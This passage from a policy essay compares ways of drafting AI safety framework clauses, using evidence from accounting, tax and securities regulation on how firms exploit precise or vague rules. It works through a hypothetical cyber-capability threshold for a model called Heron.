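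The vague test may also have been stricter. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* partly repeated this experiment with 135 people who prepare company accounts. Those who had used the phrase "the major part" said it meant 63% on average, and a threshold of 63% catches more leases than one of 75%. When the researchers kept only people whose figure was between 70% and 80%, their main result was similar but statistically weaker.

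That main result was the reversal under long-term incentives. Participants rated how likely they were to put the lease on the balance sheet, with 10 meaning definitely. Under the vague test, the average fell from 6.9 when managers could sell their shares at any time to 5.1 when they had to hold them for at least five years. Under the precise test, the same change made no significant difference. Vague wording thus left more room for incentives to affect the answer, as it had for the auditors who interpreted "reasonably estimated" to suit their own risk. The researchers found no sign that fear of regulators explained their results, so this part of Agoglia and colleagues' explanation is less secure than the effect.

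The experiments suggest that precision encourages aggressive reporting when people can arrange or interpret the facts to meet the test, and when vaguer wording would expose them to a critic they fear. Even the 75% test left participants such room, because the lease lasted seven years with an option for an eighth that counted only if the renewal rent was a bargain. In another experiment that Nelson describes, tax preparers under a stricter standard read the evidence more generously and made equally aggressive decisions. Precision constrains people better when the facts are fixed and someone checks them. A threshold on a cyber test therefore needs rules for how the test is run, because a model's score depends on its tools, its number of attempts and how hard the testers try.

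Evidence from real accounts is mixed. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (2012) compared large companies and found that those under the American standard classified more leases as operating. The median company under that standard capitalised 3% of its leases, against 10% under the international standard. But Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, studied retailers and transport companies in four countries, including Australia and Britain before and after they adopted international standards. They found that neither dropping bright lines nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased capital leases. Accountants may have kept using the old number. The 2017 study is better evidence of what happens when a drafter removes a number, because it follows countries through the change.

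### Stated purposes and strict defaults

A purpose clause states what an obligation is for and requires doubtful cases to be decided according to that purpose. If Google's promise to report on "significant" releases had stated that its purpose was to give people the report before they used a new model, the company could hardly have justified releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without one by calling the model experimental.

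Accounting has a similar idea, "substance over form", under which a transaction's economic reality matters more than its legal form. But the auditors in the 2002 survey were usually reluctant to argue substance over form when a client clearly met precise criteria, even if the standard warned that the criteria did not apply in every case. Henderson and O'Brien's result also suggests that a stated principle has little effect without an enforcer willing to tell a company that it met the test and still broke the rule. Purposes can also conflict. If a clause is meant to "protect the public while supporting innovation", each side in a dispute can quote the half that supports its position.

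If the stricter reading is the default, nobody has to win that argument, because the company must treat a doubtful case as covered until it shows otherwise. Anthropic's policy required this for Claude Opus 4. Tax law provides indirect evidence that the burden of proof matters. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, found that broad rules against tax avoidance reduced it most among firms in countries where the taxpayer has to prove its case, though those countries may also differ in other ways.

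A default of holding back doubtful models also delays harmless ones. If one doubtful model in ten is dangerous, the default holds up nine harmless models for every dangerous one. The drafter also has to say what ends the doubt, since nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. And a company that must act whenever it has doubts has a reason not to admit them. The default works better if an observable event triggers it, such as a score within ten points of the threshold or a written objection from a named safety official.

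### Clauses against splitting and avoidance

Clauses against splitting require a company to add up things it might prefer to count separately. BIS took this approach with its "linked data centers". A compute threshold for AI models could likewise combine all the training that related companies do on the same model. But the drafter has to foresee how companies might split things up and define which parts belong together.

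Many countries' tax law also includes a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. It lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that meets every specific rule but has no substantial purpose except saving tax. Cowx and Kerr studied countries that introduced or strengthened a GAAR and found that corporate tax avoidance fell, especially among firms that had avoided the most tax before. Leung, Richardson and Taylor found a similar fall among 517 Chinese firms after 2008 (*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, 2019). But China consolidated and tightened its tax law at the same time, so the GAAR may explain only part of the fall there.

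However, a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) makes tax law less certain. A company can no longer rely on having met the specific rules, and officials may challenge ordinary tax planning as well as abuse. Courts may also object. Poland introduced a GAAR in 2003, and its Constitutional Tribunal struck it down in May 2004.

An anti-avoidance clause for AI or chips could cover any product that the company would have designed differently without the rule. Such a clause would probably have covered Nvidia's A800 but not DeepSeek's V3. It could apply to a redesigned product only after the regulator notifies the company, which would keep some of the certainty of a numerical limit. Nvidia could then have sold the A800 until it received a notice, and BIS could have restricted those sales without first writing a new general rule.

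### A bright line backed by a standard

A drafter can combine a numerical threshold with a broader standard, so that an obligation covers every model above the threshold and any model below it that poses the same danger. Companies then know that a model above the threshold is covered, and they gain less by keeping a model just below it.

Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a mathematical model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue that supports combining rules and principles. In their model, judgement works better when there is good evidence about what a company has done, and fixed rules work better when the evidence is weak, because managers can then manipulate the judgement more easily. Evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is often weak, which is a reason to use a firm numerical trigger. But the tests that produce the number are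 also poor evidence, so the general standard that the trigger is meant to apply is still useful.

The cost of enforcing a principle falls mostly on the enforcer. *Principles Based versus Rules Based Accounting Standards* models an authority that must find out what kind of project a company has, as well as what the company reported. Each investigation therefore costs more, and an authority on a fixed budget deters less. Nelson recommended combining vigorous enforcement with standards vague enough to offer no safe harbour, which is feasible if the authority has enough money. A small office might do better to enforce a crude numerical threshold well.

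Companies may still restructure transactions to get around a better-drafted rule. The United States later replaced its lease standard, partly to stop companies from structuring leases to keep debt off their balance sheets. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin found that the new standard gave companies less incentive to structure leases this way, but that some shortened the period of their minimum payments to reduce the debt they had to show. Even so, lenders were better informed than before about what companies owed.

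### Official answers before the company acts

The IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004) defines an advance tax ruling as a tax authority's statement, made at a taxpayer's request, about the tax consequences of a future transaction. Taxpayers can get one in nearly every OECD country, according to the IMF's *Tax Law Technical Note* (2016). In the United States, a company sends the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a full description of its plan and may rely on the answer if it carries out the plan substantially as described.

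Yet few companies ask. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 1,436 such rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. In 2007 taxpayers also filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, so there was no shortage of disagreement. A ruling cost $10,000 and could take from three months to a year, though an IRS official would often say within 21 days which way it was likely to go. Givati thought that these costs explained only part of the low demand, and gave five strategic reasons not to ask:

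- The IRS audits only about 1% of taxpayers, but it certainly examines a transaction that someone asks about.
- Even in an audit, officials may overlook the doubtful point. A request directs them to it.
- The national office issues rulings, and its experts make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Taxpayers prefer the mistakes, because they can appeal against the bad ones and keep the good ones.
- Rulings are public, and the IRS has to treat similar taxpayers consistently. It therefore hesitates to grant a favourable reading that would cost it revenue from many others.
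- A taxpayer that has completed a transaction is committed to fighting over it. If the IRS does not want to go to court, it may give way.

Givati found two reasons for a taxpayer to ask the IRS for a ruling before a transaction. The first is that a ruling protects the taxpayer from penalties, but this protection adds little because a defensible reading of the law seldom leads to penalties anyway. The second is that the taxpayer can threaten to abandon the transaction if the ruling is unfavourable, which helps only if the IRS would collect less tax from whatever the taxpayer did instead.

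Most of this applies to an AI developer with an unclear clause in its framework. Outsiders rarely learn how the developer interpreted the clause, and a release is hard to reverse once customers depend on the model. A state that offered advance rulings without changing these incentives would probably get few requests from developers in a hurry. It could make not asking riskier, for instance by letting a developer plead good faith about an unclear clause only if it had requested a ruling. It could also promise an answer within two weeks, because a ruling that arrives after a competitor's launch is of little use.

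Applicants can also withdraw a request once they learn what the official thinks. The IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year between 2002 and 2006, and taxpayers withdrew about 320 of them, commonly after learning that the answer would be unfavourable. The IRS tells the officials who may later examine the taxpayer what answer it had planned to give. An AI regulator should do the same, because otherwise developers could ask freely and withdraw whenever the answer was going to be unfavourable.

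Publishing rulings lets competitors and critics see how the authority reads the law. The IMF's 2016 note warns of the risks of confidential rulings, and the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks whether publication is enough or governments should abolish advance rulings. But publicity discourages requests. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors have been avoiding rulings as disclosure rules have grown. An AI regulator could publish its interpretation immediately and withhold the model's details until release, when there is much less commercial reason to keep them secret.

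The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a less formal method, the no-action letter. A company describes its plan, and SEC staff may reply that they would not recommend enforcement action if it goes ahead. The letter does not bind the commissioners or the courts, so staff can give one more easily, but it protects the company less. In 1992 the staff told the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that it could leave a shareholder proposal against sexual-orientation discrimination off the ballot, and in effect the letter announced a new policy for every company. Pension funds sued because the SEC had not consulted the public, but an appeals court let the letter stand in 1995, reasoning that it bound nobody. The SEC reversed the policy in 1998. A quick informal answer to one company can thus change a rule for all of them without the public consultation that a formal rule change would require.

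### FAQs, expiry dates and protection for reliance

FAQs are available to everyone, so a company can benefit from them without revealing its plans. In an experiment by Steven Salterio and Lisa Koonce, which Nelson describes, auditors generally made clients follow earlier decisions on similar cases if those decisions were consistent. When the decisions conflicted, the auditors tended to accept the more aggressive accounting that the client preferred. This suggests that FAQs need to be consistent to be effective, because companies can choose between readings if an agency leaves contradictory answers on its website.

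Each answer added to guidance settles a case but also gives readers one more thing to find and reconcile with the rest. Nelson concluded that accountants may misapply or miss parts of a standard that has too many rules. Experienced accountants cope better, so lengthy guidance favours companies that can afford to hire them. An index or a set order of questions helps readers more than dozens of additional answers.

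Expiry dates remove old answers automatically. The cloud opinions stayed on BIS's website while the business they described changed. If each had lapsed after three years, BIS would have had to decide in 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021 whether to renew the 2009 letter, though it might have renewed it every time. EU customs authorities already set expiry dates for the binding decisions they give importers on how to classify goods. These decisions normally last three years.

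Having opinions expire creates work for the agency and a risk for the company. A company whose data centre takes ten years to pay for itself needs more than three years of certainty, and an overworked agency may let a sound opinion lapse because nobody has time to renew it. If the company applies for renewal before the deadline, the opinion could therefore remain valid until the agency decides.

Companies will not trust official answers unless they can rely on them without fear of later punishment. To get this protection, a company must usually have disclosed the relevant facts and acted as it described. Under EU customs law, authorities that revoke a classification decision can let an importer keep using it for up to six months for contracts it has already signed. An AI regulator could protect a developer from fines for a release it had approved but still require new safeguards if the model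 later proved dangerous. If approval also ruled out new safeguards, developers would hurry to obtain lenient answers while officials knew little about a new capability, and the public would bear the consequences for years.

### Fixing the reading before the result is known

A developer can also commit itself by writing down what a clause means before seeing a model's test results. The record should include borderline examples and the evidence that would count against the company, because an equally vague explanation would leave a vague clause just as open to interpretation. Nelson reports a study by Jeffrey Wilks in which audit managers were more likely to agree with a partner's preliminary opinion if they heard it before examining the evidence. Engineers who know the chief executive wants a model released by Friday are in a similar position.

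Medical research has used this method on a large scale. Since 2000, researchers running large heart-disease trials with US government money have had to register their main outcome publicly in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 earlier trials had found a significant benefit, but only 2 of 25 later ones did. Standard treatment had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The main drawback of committing early is rigidity, since testers sometimes learn during a test that it measures the wrong thing. In that case, they could record what they changed, why they changed it and the result under the original reading.

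A company that has to publish changes before they take effect can't amend a clause in the week it becomes inconvenient. Since 2023, directors and officers of US listed companies who want legal protection for a prearranged plan to trade their company's shares have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting it. The wait starts again if they change the amount, price or timing of the trades. By the time they can trade, any inside information they had is likely to be public or out of date. A similar wait would have kept Anthropic's original standard on insider theft in force for Claude Opus 4. A developer should still be able to strengthen a safeguard immediately, so only changes that weaken a commitment need a delay. Some changes strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another, and the company would have an interest in calling them improvements.

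The most demanding process is to give an outside body the final say on what the rules mean. Auditors have a similar role for company accounts, but they made clients correct only 44% of the attempts in the 2002 survey. The client pays the auditor and can hire another. An outside body interpreting safety frameworks would need a fixed term, access to the model and an income that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

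Precise wording would help an outside body that has to interpret a rule. *Audit Committee Support for Auditors* reports that audit committee members backed the auditor more strongly in a dispute with management when the accounting issue allowed precise measurement. An outside body with only the word "appropriate" to rely on may have the legal right to decide but still struggle to overrule a company that knows its model much better.

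### One clause written three ways

Suppose a developer wants a clearer version of the kind of clause that caused the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Its new model, Heron, completes 57 of 100 simulated cyberattacks with one attempt at each. It completes 66 with a planning program that the developer sells as an add-on. Heron cannot work alone for more than a few hours. The developer wants to release the model and the add-on in three weeks but needs six weeks to finish a monitor that can block dangerous requests.

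A bright-line rule might read: "A model has High cyber capability if it completes at least 60 of the 100 listed tasks, with one attempt at each. The developer must not release a High model without a monitor that blocks dangerous requests."

**Standard.** "The developer must apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model that could significantly help people carry out serious cyberattacks."

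A clause that combines these practices could read: "This clause is meant to keep attackers from using a model before a working monitor is in place, and doubtful cases must be decided in line with that purpose. A model has High cyber capability if it completes at least 60 of the 100 listed tasks, with one attempt at each and any tool the developer supplies, or if it could otherwise significantly help people carry out serious cyberattacks. If it completes 50 to 59, the developer must treat it as High unless the outside evaluator finds that it is not. The developer must not release a High model without a monitor that blocks dangerous requests, whether or not the model can act alone. Selling parts of a system separately does not change the result."

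Under the bright line, the developer tests Heron by itself, records a score of 57 and releases it in three weeks without the monitor. Critics object that customers will be using a system that scores 66. The developer answers that the clause applies to a "model" and the add-on is not a model. Nobody argues about autonomy any more, because it is not part of the clause.

Selling the add-on separately does not help the developer under this standard, which depends on how much help attackers would get. But the developer can argue that Heron adds little to the tools hackers already have, and that a system which works for only a few hours could not "significantly" help with a serious attack. The second argument revives the dispute over autonomy. If the developer loses on both, it can still claim that reviewing suspicious activity afterward is "appropriate". It will probably release on schedule, and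 a court may decide years later whether it should have.

Under the combination, Heron with the add-on is rated High, and the developer has to wait six weeks for the monitor. The developer can instead withdraw the add-on and ask the evaluator to clear Heron alone. If the evaluator agrees within three weeks, the developer can keep the original date. But customers might build a similar planning program in a few days, so the evaluator has to consider what Heron can do with tools the developer does not supply.

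| Question about Heron | Bright line | Standard | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the model be able to work alone for long periods? | No | Disputed | No |
| Does the add-on count? | Disputed | Yes, as part of the help attackers get | Yes |
| Is review after the event enough? | No | Disputed | No |
| Is a score of 57 low enough? | Yes | No score decides it | The evaluator decides |
| Is the evaluator competent and independent? | Does not arise | Does not arise | Disputed |

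The combination has other weak points. The developer might publish instructions for building a planner and deny that instructions are a "tool" it supplies. The default doesn't apply to a model scoring 49, though the wording about significant help could still cover it. If Heron alone is harmless and the evaluator takes five weeks, the developer loses two weeks of sales for no gain in safety. Every version that uses the test will need a new test once most models complete nearly every task.

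The developer could test the drafts before adopting one. It could give each version and the facts about Heron to a separate group of engineers and lawyers from outside the company, and tell half of each group that the launch depends on their answer. If that information changed many more answers under one draft than under the others, that draft would leave the most room for a convenient reading. The groups should also mark the words they relied on, so the drafters know which ones to rewrite.
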